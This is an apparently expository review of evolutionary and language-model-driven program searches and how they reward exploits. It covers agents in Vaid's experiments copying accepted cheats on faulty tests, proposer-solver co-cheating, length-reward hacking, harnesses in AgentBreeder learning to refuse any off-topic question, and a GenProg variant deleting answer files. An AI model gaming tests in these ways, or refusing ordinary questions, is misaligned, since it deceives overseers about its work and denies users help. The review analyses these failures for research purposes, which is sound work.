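In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) studied a process closer to a component search than simple best-of-n sampling of answers is. Agents running on the language model GLM-4.7 wrote programs to find the DNA patterns that mark where particular proteins, called transcription factors, attach. The search scored each program on 15 of these proteins. Smith then tested saved programs on 53 proteins, using ordinary stretches of the human genome for comparison. The score on this held-out test is the probability that a program ranks a sequence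 where the protein binds above one where it doesn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In one run, called G_5, an agent kept revising a program and the search kept the best version. The held-out score was 0.816 for an early version and 0.844 for one from the middle of the run, but only 0.699 for a late version, after heavy optimisation against the proxy score that the search used. Meanwhile, the proxy score rose to 1.019. A probability can't exceed 1, so the proxy must have included something else, perhaps the speed bonus that the evaluator also calculated.

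That was the steepest fall within any lineage in the study. In runs with a much shorter prompt, the held-out score was still rising midway, from 0.859 to 0.874. But Smith saw a similar decline in open-source evolutionary systems on the same task. Versions from the middle of those runs scored about 0.85 to 0.86. The final versions, whose proxy scores were close to 1, scored 0.58 to 0.60 or found no patterns in real data.

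A program that finds nothing in real data isn't doing the task, so at least some of these high scores came from exploits. Others may have come from overspecialisation, where programs fit the 15 test proteins too closely. The held-out score falls in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Smith also names a trick, "return-stuffing", found in 13 of 61 cases from the agents with the shortest prompt. It presumably resembles the purchasing prompt that returns every figure.

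### Why selection alone is enough

The decline in run G_5 could have come from the repeated revision, since each version built on the last. To test this, Smith collected programs that separate agents had each written in one go, 114 from one prompt and 88 from another. None descended from another or used another's score. Smith then simulated drawing N programs from a pool, keeping the one with the highest proxy score, and checking its held-out score.

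With the first pool, the winner's held-out score fell as N grew, because the program with the highest proxy score did very badly on the held-out test and larger draws were more likely to include it. A draw of 15 includes it about one time in eight, while a search through all 114 always picks it. The theory section explains the same arithmetic for rare exploits.

The programs in the pool were independent, so the decline can't have come from flaws that accumulated over generations or from an agent that gradually learned the scoring rule. The language model happened to write one misleading program, and choosing the top scorer was enough to make it the result of the search. A designer who samples widely without iterating is therefore still at risk.

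The experiment shows that this can happen but provides little evidence of how often. It found one bad program in 114, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 20 to one in 4,500. The second pool contained no such program, and the winner's held-out score there rose with N and then levelled off. The study also covers only one task and one language model.

Revision still affects how high the proxy score gets. The highest proxy score from a single attempt was 0.869, well below the 1.019 of run G_5. The proxy was also a poor guide to the best programs. Of the 197 single attempts that Smith tested, the one with the highest held-out score, 0.876, had a proxy score of 0.802, so a search that returned the program with the highest proxy score would have discarded it.

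### Agents that copy each other's cheats

A data leak briefly let agents in Smith's study read the leaderboard. Two of them submitted identical copies of the winning program from run G_5, the run whose held-out score had collapsed. Smith deleted those runs and all others from the same period.

The accident illustrates a way for exploits to spread that the takeover calculations leave out. Those calculations cover only *inheritance*, in which an exploit passes from a parent to its descendants. In *copying*, an agent whose parent lacked the exploit sees it in a shared record and adopts it. In *joint adaptation*, a component and its evaluator change together until they share the same error. Deleting the affected lineage stops inheritance, but agents can keep copying an exploit as long as it stays in the record. Under joint adaptation, even a clean component will pick up the error again because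 the evaluator rewards it.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied copying in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions told them not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

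Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams after Vaid removed it from their instructions.

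Ninety-four per cent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, Vaid planted different numbers of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
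| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for related models or other settings. In a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### What a rejected label does

An acceptance rule is supposed to keep exploits out of a population. Vaid tested how well rejection stops agents from copying a cheat by showing them the same cheat with different labels. They copied it most often when it was labelled accepted, but most of them also copied it when it was labelled rejected. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater lowered copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59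 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations, and the experiments support both. First, agents may treat the accepted label as permission. The sentence about acceptance alone made many agents cheat when they had no cheat to copy, and agents often cited the earlier acceptance in their written reasoning. Second, the record may give agents a method, since it contains working code that passes a test no correct program can pass. This would explain why agents copied rejected cheats. Showing single agents a working cheat without saying where it came from had a smaller effect, raising cheating from 4 to 12 of 60.

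Many component searches create similar conditions because they show the language model a ranked list of earlier programs, as FunSearch does, or records of failed attempts. If models respond to those records as Vaid's agents did, an exploit that the search rejected could still spread to the next variant through the log. Vaid didn't test this, but suggests checking next whether deleting rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

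The effect of seeing an accepted cheat partly carried over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen one cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The effect therefore depended mostly on what was still in the conversation. A designer can clear a conversation more easily than a search's population, which the search needs to make progress.

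### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating would spread from a single agent. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels showing whether it had been accepted or rejected. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later.

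Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. Some of that gap may have causes other than copying, because Vaid planted only one cheater per network and the other exposures arose during the run. A harder problem, for instance, could lead to more cheating throughout a network. In a separate test, seeing honest teammates fail also raised cheating, from 0 to 14 per cent. But the experiments with planted records assigned exposure directly, so they leave little doubt that agents copy cheating.

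Warnings slowed the spread. When the honest agents posted messages saying the test was faulty, 12 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without the messages. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In a team experiment, 82 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if the cheat had no label.

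On a second problem, none of the networks' 3,055 agents cheated, so the cheating didn't persist there. The set-up also makes cheating unusually tempting, because honest work can never pass. In an ordinary search, honest variants can also score well, and an exploit has to beat them. Vaid's figures are probably too high for such a search, although they may be realistic for one that has stalled, where an exploit is the only change that still raises the score.

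### Question writers and solvers that share errors

In the experiments so far, the evaluator stayed fixed while variants exploited it. Some self-improving systems also produce their own tests. Dr. Zero, for example, trains search agents without human-written questions. One model, the *proposer*, reads documents and writes questions with answers, and another, the *solver*, trains on them. The solver's results on new questions then determine the proposer's reward.

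Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *False Frontiers*, found that the two models increasingly agree on wrong answers, which they call *co-cheating*. The name doesn't imply any intention to cooperate. It follows from the way the proposer earns its reward. The solver answers each question five times, and if k of its answers match the proposer's, the reward is

(5 − k)/4 when k is between 1 and 4, and zero otherwise

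The proposer therefore gets the most reward when exactly one of the solver's answers matches its own, which should indicate a question that is hard but possible. A question with a wrong answer normally gets no reward, because the solver never gives that answer. But the proposer may misread a document, and the solver may then train on the mistake. If the proposer makes the same mistake in a later question from that document, the solver may repeat it in one of five attempts. The faulty question then gets the full reward, and the proposer learns to write more like it.

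Chen and colleagues saved the questions and answers from three rounds of training with two Qwen models, of 4 and 9 billion parameters. After training, a stronger model checked them against the original documents. In the first round, the proposer and solver agreed on a wrong answer in 0.4 per cent of cases with the smaller model and 0.3 per cent with the larger. By the third round, the figures were 6.1 and 8.8 per cent. Over the same period, cases where the solver was right but lost credit because the proposer was wrong became less common. Harder questions don't readily explain why the two would settle on the same wrong answer, though they could explain more wrong answers overall.

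One remedy is to check each question before training on it. Chen and colleagues had the model answer every question three times with the document and three times without, and kept the question only if the two majority answers agreed. This lowered false agreement only to 5.7 and 7.2 per cent. All the answers came from the same model, so they could share a mistake.

### CrossFit

The main remedy, CrossFit, changes which solver scores the proposer. It divides the documents into two groups and trains an extra solver on each. Each extra solver scores questions from the group it wasn't trained on, so it can't have learned a mistake from the proposer's answers about those documents. The main solver still trains on all the questions.

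With CrossFit, false agreement in the third round was 3.0 per cent for the smaller model and 3.7 per cent for the larger. To find out which part of the method mattered, Chen and colleagues scored 3,000 saved questions with solvers trained on different material.

| Solver that scores the questions | False agreement, 4 billion | False agreement, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The original solver | 5.8% | 7.3% |
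| Separate solver, trained on the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Separate solver, trained on all documents | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Separate solver, questions divided at random | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Separate solver, documents divided into groups | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Using a separate evaluator made almost no difference by itself. Splitting individual questions at random helped a little, but two questions from the same document could still end up on opposite sides of the split and contain the same mistake. The error nearly disappeared only when the solver used for scoring had not trained on anything derived from the document. The same reasoning applies to any search whose evaluator learns from the variants it scores, so a new copy of the evaluator offers little protection if it has trained on the same material.

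False agreement fell less in the live loop than with the saved questions, probably in part because the proposer keeps adapting to whichever solver scores it. The two solvers also share any errors in the original model they both came from, and documents in different groups can contain overlapping evidence.

The trained agents also improved on public benchmarks. On 1,325 questions from seven benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 38.4 per cent before self-training, 40.0 after ordinary Dr. Zero and 48.8 with CrossFit. The larger model averaged 40.9, 42.8 and 51.2 per cent respectively. Checking the questions in advance raised ordinary Dr. Zero's average by less than a percentage point, which is within the sampling error of a test this size.

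The loop wasted much of its training, though even with co-cheating the agents ended slightly better than they began. CrossFit's gain of more than 8 points is surprisingly large for a method that removed shared errors from 3 to 5 per cent of cases. The benefit seems real for these models, but reducing co-cheating may not account for all of it, since CrossFit may also have led the proposer to write better questions in other respects.

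### Do evolution strategies exploit less?

There is some evidence that one evolutionary method is less prone to exploits than the usual way of training language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used *evolution strategies* to change all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each round, the method makes 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise to each copy's weights, and scores the copies. It then updates the model as follows:

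new weights = old weights + α × average of (score × noise)

where α sets the size of the step and the scores are relative to the round's average. Noise that came with a high score pulls the weights towards it, and noise that came with a low score pushes them away. No single copy wins, so the method differs from most of the searches described so far.

Qiu and colleagues compared two ways of training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give short answers. One was evolution strategies, and the other was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so a model could exploit it by writing a few meaningless characters. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned this exploit when the penalty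 for moving away from the original model was weak or absent. Models trained with evolution strategies earned similar rewards without any such penalty and never produced the nonsense answers.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the noise in evolution strategies protects against exploits. Evolution strategies improve the average score of a whole neighbourhood of slightly different models. An exploit that depends on precise weights stops working when noise changes them, so it adds little to that average. GRPO varies individual words, and it can find a single symbol that earns a high reward. Qiu and colleagues say this explanation still needs direct evidence.

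If they are right, the method would protect against fragile exploits much better than sturdy ones. A general habit, such as padding answers or listing every possible figure, would probably survive small changes to the weights, and nothing in the method would then discourage it.

The experiment is small, covering one model and one task with four runs for each setting, and the paper doesn't report how often GRPO found the exploit. The main results for evolution strategies come from eight runs. If the method found the exploit in 30 per cent of runs, all eight would still be clean about 6 per cent of the time. A stronger penalty also stopped GRPO from using the exploit, so the advantage of evolution strategies may be that they need less tuning. Gao and colleagues, however, found that such a penalty did no more than early stopping, which suggests that its value depends on the reward.

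Replies to this work have mostly concerned a different kind of damage, the loss of a model's earlier abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that evolution strategies nearly match GRPO on the tasks they train for but cause more forgetting and make larger, more widespread changes to the weights. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found large changes to the weights, but only a small share of them affected performance, and forgetting didn't necessarily follow. Given several attempts, models trained with evolution strategies also solved a wider range of problems than GRPO-trained models.

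Neither reply settles whether evolution strategies resist exploits, so that claim still rests mainly on the experiment with short answers. The claim also doesn't extend to evolutionary search in general. When a language model rewrites programs and the search keeps the top scorers, the search doesn't average over similar variants. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes exploits as a frequent problem in AlphaEvolve experiments.

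## Experiments on diversity and specialisation

*Premature convergence* happens when the members of an evolving population become so alike that they stop producing better offspring, even though better variants exist. The takeover in the purchasing example could lead to it. Researchers have studied it since the 1970s, and searches driven by language models use most of the remedies they developed. *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve, GEPA and a system called CodeEvolve each use a different one. These remedies keep more kinds of variant alive, but the evidence that they lead to better components is mixed, and they give little protection against exploits.

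### How searches keep their variants different

The *island model* divides a population into groups that evolve separately and exchange some of their best members. A strong variant can take over its own island quickly, but it reaches the others only by migration. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves programs for finding documents, moves the top fraction of each island's programs to neighbouring islands at fixed intervals. *LoongFlow* (2025) arranges its islands in a ring and allows migration only when the difference in diversity between neighbours exceeds a threshold. With eight islands in a ring and migration to both neighbours every ten generations, a variant's descendants need 31 to 40 generations to reach the farthest island.

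*Niching* makes similar variants compete mainly with one another. In *crowding*, a new variant replaces the existing one it most resembles. *Fitness sharing* divides each variant's score by the number of variants like it. Suppose the exploit that lists every figure scores 16, an honest prompt scores 10, and copies of the two fill a population of 20. Under sharing, the population settles at about 12 exploits and 8 honest prompts, because every copy then has about the same shared score.

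*Novelty search*, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, drops the score and selects the variants that behave least like those already seen. A milder version keeps the score but discards near-duplicates. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) does this by comparing *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text or program. It can also use a language model to check whether a program is really new.

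In *MAP-Elites*, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, the designer chooses a few features, such as a program's length and memory use, and divides their values into a grid. *DéjàQ* (2026) describes how the search draws a stored variant, changes it, scores the result and works out which cell it belongs to. The search keeps the new variant if that cell is empty or if the variant scores higher than the current occupant. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) points out that variants therefore compete only within a cell, so a long program never has to beat a short one to survive. Because ten values for each of six features would make a million cells, *LEVI* replaces the grid with 50 centre points spread over the feature space and assigns each program to the nearest.

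The simplest approach is to keep every working variant in an archive and give each some chance of reproducing. The Darwin Gödel Machine, described below, is the best-known example.

### Measuring diversity

Kenneth De Jong, who studied genetic algorithms in the 1970s, counted a gene as converged once 95 per cent of the population had the same value for it. Prompts and programs have no fixed list of genes, so researchers count distinct variants or filled grid cells, or measure how much the texts or embeddings differ. These methods can give very different results for the same population.

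*Mutation Without Variation* counted program skeletons, the structures left when constants and variables are ignored. The median chain of 300 model-written mutations contained only about ten distinct skeletons. Most of the new programs repeated an earlier skeleton with different constants or variables.

*An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) found a similar gap in complete searches. When models designed molecules, a standard measure of chemical diversity stayed between 0.46 and 0.59, even as the dominant core structures came to account for 66 to 94 per cent of the selected molecules. In code, the share of five-token sequences that two programs do not have in common stayed between 0.55 and 0.72 with three of the models, while the programs relied on a narrow set of approaches. The paper found strong evidence of such a collapse in 13 of 25 runs on one test problem and in none of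 25 on another.

Even a sophisticated measure of diversity can mislead. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) calculates an entropy from how crowded the area around each solution's embedding is. If all solutions have equal weight, the formula gives its maximum both when they are far apart and when they are identical, because the areas are equally crowded in both cases. A loss of diversity also does not always mean that something has gone wrong, since a population should become more alike when it has found the best region.

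### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files, and the language models behind the agents never changed. At each step, a model reads the record of an agent's failed task and suggests one improvement, which the agent makes to its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores no higher than its parent.

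The chance that an agent becomes a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where a is the share of tasks it solves and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth. After nine working children its weight is down to 0.05, roughly level with the weaker agent's. The first factor also flattens out at high scores, so an agent that solves 95 per cent of tasks gets only twice the weight of one that solves half. An agent with an exploit can't monopolise the draw by itself. But its children start with no children of their own, so its lineage can still grow.

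Each run produced 80 new agents. SWE-bench consists of repairs to real software projects, and Polyglot of programming exercises in several languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search subset) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the top scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always modifies the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |

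Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe the version that always modifies the newest agent as the test without an archive. It achieved almost nothing, but it also had no selection by score, since it built on the newest agent however bad that agent was. The version that always modifies the top scorer is a fairer test of whether weaker parents help. It finished 10.3 points behind the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points behind on Polyglot, where 8 points is four tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the whole Polyglot gap. There were no repeat runs on SWE-bench, where a single run costs about $22,000.

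The best SWE-bench agent's ancestry gives some direct support for keeping weaker variants. Two of its ancestors, from steps 4 and 56, scored below their parents, and a search that always built on the top scorer would not have built on them. However, most agents attempted only 60 tasks, so a small drop in score could have been due to chance.

An archive also does not correct the scores. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the evolved agent solved 30.7 per cent of tasks and the starting agent 14.2 per cent, a gain of 16.5 points, compared with 24 on the subset used in the search. The full benchmark includes that subset, so the gain on unseen tasks was presumably smaller still. The 50 per cent score on SWE-bench comes from tasks that the search used, so it is probably somewhat too high as well.

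To see whether the agents had become overspecialised, Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave them different language models and swapped the benchmarks.

| Evolved agent | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| From SWE-bench | SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| From SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
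| From Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| From Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| From Polyglot | Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent evolved there, which is good evidence that it had learned something general. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained just over 1 point with each Claude model, which could easily be noise. The search may largely have fitted that agent to o3-mini, the model that answered the Polyglot tasks during the run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues treat all these results as signs of generality, which seems too generous for the last two rows. They also evolved an agent on Python tasks alone, and it did about as well in other languages as one evolved on tasks in all the languages. None of these tests includes an agent evolved without the archive, so they can't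 show whether the archive prevents overspecialisation.

### DarwinX and the preserve-and-extend rule

An edit to a harness that fixes one family of tasks often breaks another. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, a system from Salesforce, try to prevent this with an acceptance rule they call *preserve-and-extend*. Let p be the share of attempts at a task that a harness solves, and let Δ be the child's p minus the parent's. Over all the tasks tested,

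gain g = Σ Δ

regression R = Σ max(0, −Δ)

and a child qualifies only if g > 0 and R ≤ δ, where δ is a fixed tolerance. In the purchasing example, replacing the even prompt with the look-up specialist wins three questions and loses two, so g is 1 and R is 2. An average score would accept the specialist, while this rule rejects it if δ is 1.

The regression R adds up losses without subtracting gains, so test noise always pushes it upwards. Suppose parent and child are equally good, each solves each of 20 tasks half the time, and each gets three attempts per task. The child will show a regression of about 3.1 tasks on average, and it has a 46 per cent chance of showing a positive gain. On tasks like these, a small δ would block nearly every child, while a large δ would let real losses through. DarwinX therefore uses the rule only as a first filter. A language model reviews the evidence, and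 a promoted child must pass further tests, including on tasks its ancestors solved, before it can become a parent.

In DarwinX, the parent is usually the confirmed harness with the largest total measured gain along its line of descent. This total can rise while quality falls, as described in the theory section. The repeat tests should reduce this problem but can't remove it.

The archive keeps every harness, including those that do worse overall but solve something no other harness does. DarwinX can merge the edits of several such specialists, and it keeps the result only if

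S(merged) ⊇ S(v₁) ∪ S(v₂) ∪ …

where S is the set of tasks a harness solves. In other words, the merged harness must solve every task that any of its sources solved.

The clearest test of this used TerminalWorld, a set of command-line tasks. During the search, the score on a changing subset of the 94 training tasks rose from 50.5 to 100 per cent, a gain of 49.5 points. On 41 held-out tasks, the original harness solved 25 and the final one solved 28, or 68.3 per cent, a gain of 7.3 points. The two gains aren't strictly comparable because the training subset changed during the search, but a perfect training score was clearly a poor predictor of performance on new tasks.

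Four specialists from the archive solved 24, 25, 26 and 27 of the held-out tasks, each a different subset, and the merged harness solved 28. This is very weak evidence for keeping a diverse archive, though Zhang, Dai and colleagues call it direct evidence. The merged harness beat the best specialist by one task, with a single attempt at each task, and if all five harnesses were equally good it would still have come first about one time in five. It also beat Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by one task, a margin that Zhang, Dai and colleagues call suggestive. Its three-task lead over the original harness could also easily be due to chance (p = 0.45).

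Their largest gain did not come from merging. In a run on browser tasks, the success rate on 1,260 held-out tasks rose from 43.5 to 93.0 per cent, after an audit described in a later section. The search tried several merges and reverted all of them, and the improvement arose through a single short line of descent. The specialists may have had few complementary strengths to combine on these tasks.

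The preserve-and-extend rule has slightly better support. On Terminal-Bench, the evolved harness raised the success rate from 75.5 to 83.2 per cent. It did better on 36 of the 88 tasks, the same on 43 and worse on nine. The rule should produce this pattern, but there is no run without the rule for comparison, and the search used the same tasks. Zhang, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested the archive, the choice of parents or the merging separately.

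### Searching for safety and capability together

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) used niches to pursue both capability and safety. It evolves harnesses that coordinate several language-model agents, scores each harness on both goals, and groups the harnesses into niches by the embeddings of their names and code. It draws parents from each niche's *Pareto front*, the harnesses that no other in the niche can beat on one goal without doing worse on the other.

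The search began with seven hand-written harnesses and ran for 20 generations, once for each of three capability benchmarks. Safety scores on held-out questions rose by an average of 79.4 per cent relative to the best original harness, but the gains varied widely between runs. The original scored 40.8 per cent, and the harnesses selected from the three runs scored 86.0, 84.4 and 49.2 per cent.

Rosser and Foerster report that capability held steady or improved, which was true for general knowledge and science questions. But the harness chosen for reading comprehension scored 62.0, below both the best of the original harnesses (78.0) and the simplest (66.6).

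One harness in the science run scored 95.2 per cent on safety but only 49.6 on a separate test of helpfulness, where the simplest original harness scored 86.8. Rosser and Foerster explain that some harnesses had learned to refuse any question outside their subject, which the safety test rewarded, and they excluded those harnesses when choosing the best one. The Pareto front could not have removed such a harness, because nothing can dominate the variant with the highest safety score. That variant stays on its group's front and remains available as a parent, however unhelpful it is.

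They also reversed the safety score to see whether the search would find dangerous harnesses. After ten generations, the worst harness gave unsafe answers 81.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 per cent for the worst original, which is well within the margin of error. A version of the search that ignored safety scored lower than the two-goal search on reading comprehension (72.3 against 79.0) but slightly higher on science (41.2 against 39.2). Both versions grouped similar harnesses into niches, so the experiment can't show whether the niches helped.

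### Comparisons with simpler searches

The largest test of diversity constraints found no reliable benefit. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) started from a greedy search that always modifies the best program so far, then added the parts of OpenEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, one at a time. They tested 30 designs on three mathematical problems with four models of 3 to 120 billion parameters, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. They ran each design five times on each of the 12 combinations of model and problem, and counted only the best of the five runs.

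Choosing parents from several top programs instead of one brought no significant gain. The most successful design usually modified the best program, but one time in five it picked a parent from the whole history. It won on at least seven of the 12 combinations in 91 per cent of comparisons with resampled greedy runs. This advantage was not significant after Gupta and colleagues corrected for the number of designs they had tried, which raised the p-value from 0.023 to 0.678. The complete OpenEvolve recipe, with MAP-Elites and islands, came last, winning on at least seven combinations in only 3 per cent of comparisons.

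The greedy search still had some diversity between its five runs, which were independent and so amounted to islands without migration. The experiment therefore tested whether diversity within a run adds anything to the diversity between runs. The problems have exact scores, so the study tested diversity only as a remedy for premature convergence, not as protection against candidates that score well by luck.

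Variety between runs helped a little. In simulations based on the stored results, Gupta and colleagues started 12 runs with different designs and cut them to five, then two, then one as the runs progressed. The average score was 85.75 per cent, compared with 84.35 for five greedy runs on the same budget. Five different designs without any cuts scored 84.54, so most of the gain came from dropping weak runs early.

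Smaller studies are more favourable to diversity. On circle packing, one of the problems Gupta and colleagues used, *ShinkaEvolve* found that a greedy search improved quickly and then stalled, while weighted sampling of parents kept improving. Rejecting near-duplicates also helped a great deal. These results may not conflict with the null result, since a greedy search that gets stuck on its first attempt can still succeed in one of five restarts. *Digital Red Queen* also reports a benefit from diversity in Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer.

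The experiments in *LEVI* suggest that diversity matters more when a task has several good types of algorithm. LEVI starts with a set of deliberately different programs, including weak ones, and stores them by features of their code and behaviour. On a task of ordering database transactions, where one type of algorithm dominated, using simpler features gave almost the same score as the full set (68.0 against 68.3). On a task of scheduling work on cheap computers that can be withdrawn at any moment, where several types were worth keeping, using simpler features lowered the score from 50.2 to 45.2.

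Starting from a single program instead of a varied set lowered the scores more, to 62.8 and 42.3. Each version had only three runs, but the spread between runs was small compared with most of these gaps. With the same model and number of evaluations, LEVI also beat OpenEvolve on the transaction task, 67.6 to 59.9, although both use a MAP-Elites grid. The initial contents of the grid seem to matter at least as much as having a grid.

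### Exploits that fit every niche

A diversity constraint can keep a lucky or narrow winner from displacing every alternative, but an exploit that works in all kinds of prompts can still spread to all of them. The instruction to list every possible figure fits into prompts of any length, whether or not they write code. Suppose the purchasing company stores its prompts in a full grid of 20 cells, and one cell acquires the exploit. The search draws parents evenly from the cells, children inherit the exploit, and each child lands in a random cell. Because the exploit earns a perfect score, no prompt without it can retake a cell. On average, the exploit fills the grid after about 142 children, or between nine and ten generations at 15 children each. Without the grid, it could take over in three generations.

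The delay is useful if somebody is checking the variants, because prompts that don't exploit the score survive longer and the company can return to them. If nobody is checking, the grid ends up with 20 prompts that look different but all exploit the score. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) deliberately uses MAP-Elites to collect exploits, keeping the strongest one found in each cell.

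Real systems have the same weakness. AlphaEvolve's MAP-Elites grid has not prevented the frequent exploits that *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive also did not stop an agent from gaming a test for hallucination (see the next section).

A prompt with a lucky score spreads less easily through a grid, because its children need lucky scores of their own to win other cells, at least when the test questions are new. But MAP-Elites stores each occupant's winning score, so the lock-in described earlier can happen separately in every cell, with a lucky occupant keeping out better prompts of the same kind. The highest score in the grid is still subject to the optimiser's curse.

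Protection against narrow specialists depends on which features the designer sorts by. If the company sorts its prompts by length and tone, the look-up specialist can score highest in every cell and displace the prompts that can handle calculations. If it sorts them by how well they handle calculations, some of those prompts survive. GEPA has a similar effect because it keeps prompts that score highest on individual test items.

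Variants can also differ on a feature without differing in any useful way. RankEvolve sorts programs by length and by how much their text differs from the rest of the population. A program padded with unused code is longer and less like the others, so it can fill an empty cell while doing exactly what its parent did. Features based on behaviour are harder to fake, but some are only slightly harder. For example, a pointless delay can change a program's running time.

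## Case reports from running searches

Researchers designed most of the experiments above to study failure. The cases below come from people who wanted a faster program, a better agent or a new mathematical construction, and who published what went wrong. Their reports are weak evidence about causes because nobody varied one thing at a time, but they show which flaws get into evaluators that competent engineers wrote for real use.

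### Stories from digital evolution

The problem is older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them.

Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some of the winners were tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far a creature's lowest block rose from the ground. The new winners scored almost ten times better, but he discovered only by watching them that each was a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air instead of jumping.

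Two more cases concern GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty programs. In one trial, GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. The winning repair always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. In another trial, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in files. Perfect scores suddenly appeared throughout the population, although the programs were still broken. One variant had deleted the answer files, and without them the scoring code gave every variant full marks.

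That exploit reached the whole population without inheritance or copying, because one variant damaged an evaluator that all of them shared. The takeover calculations don't cover cases like this. Once every variant has a perfect score, selection is random, and removing the variant that caused the damage doesn't help until somebody restores the files.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

A CUDA kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on an Nvidia graphics chip. Few engineers can write fast ones. On 20 February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that evolves kernels, which Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) describe in *The AI CUDA Engineer*. The system translates an operation from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into a kernel and checks that both give the same result within a tolerance. Language models then rewrite the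 kernel for speed, four proposals at a time. Their prompt includes up to five earlier kernels that passed the check, ordered from slowest to fastest.

The goal was to do the same work in less time, and each kernel that passed the check was scored by its speed-up over PyTorch. Lange and colleagues reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 benchmark tasks. The median speed-up on those tasks was 1.52 times, and a few operations ran at least 50 times faster.

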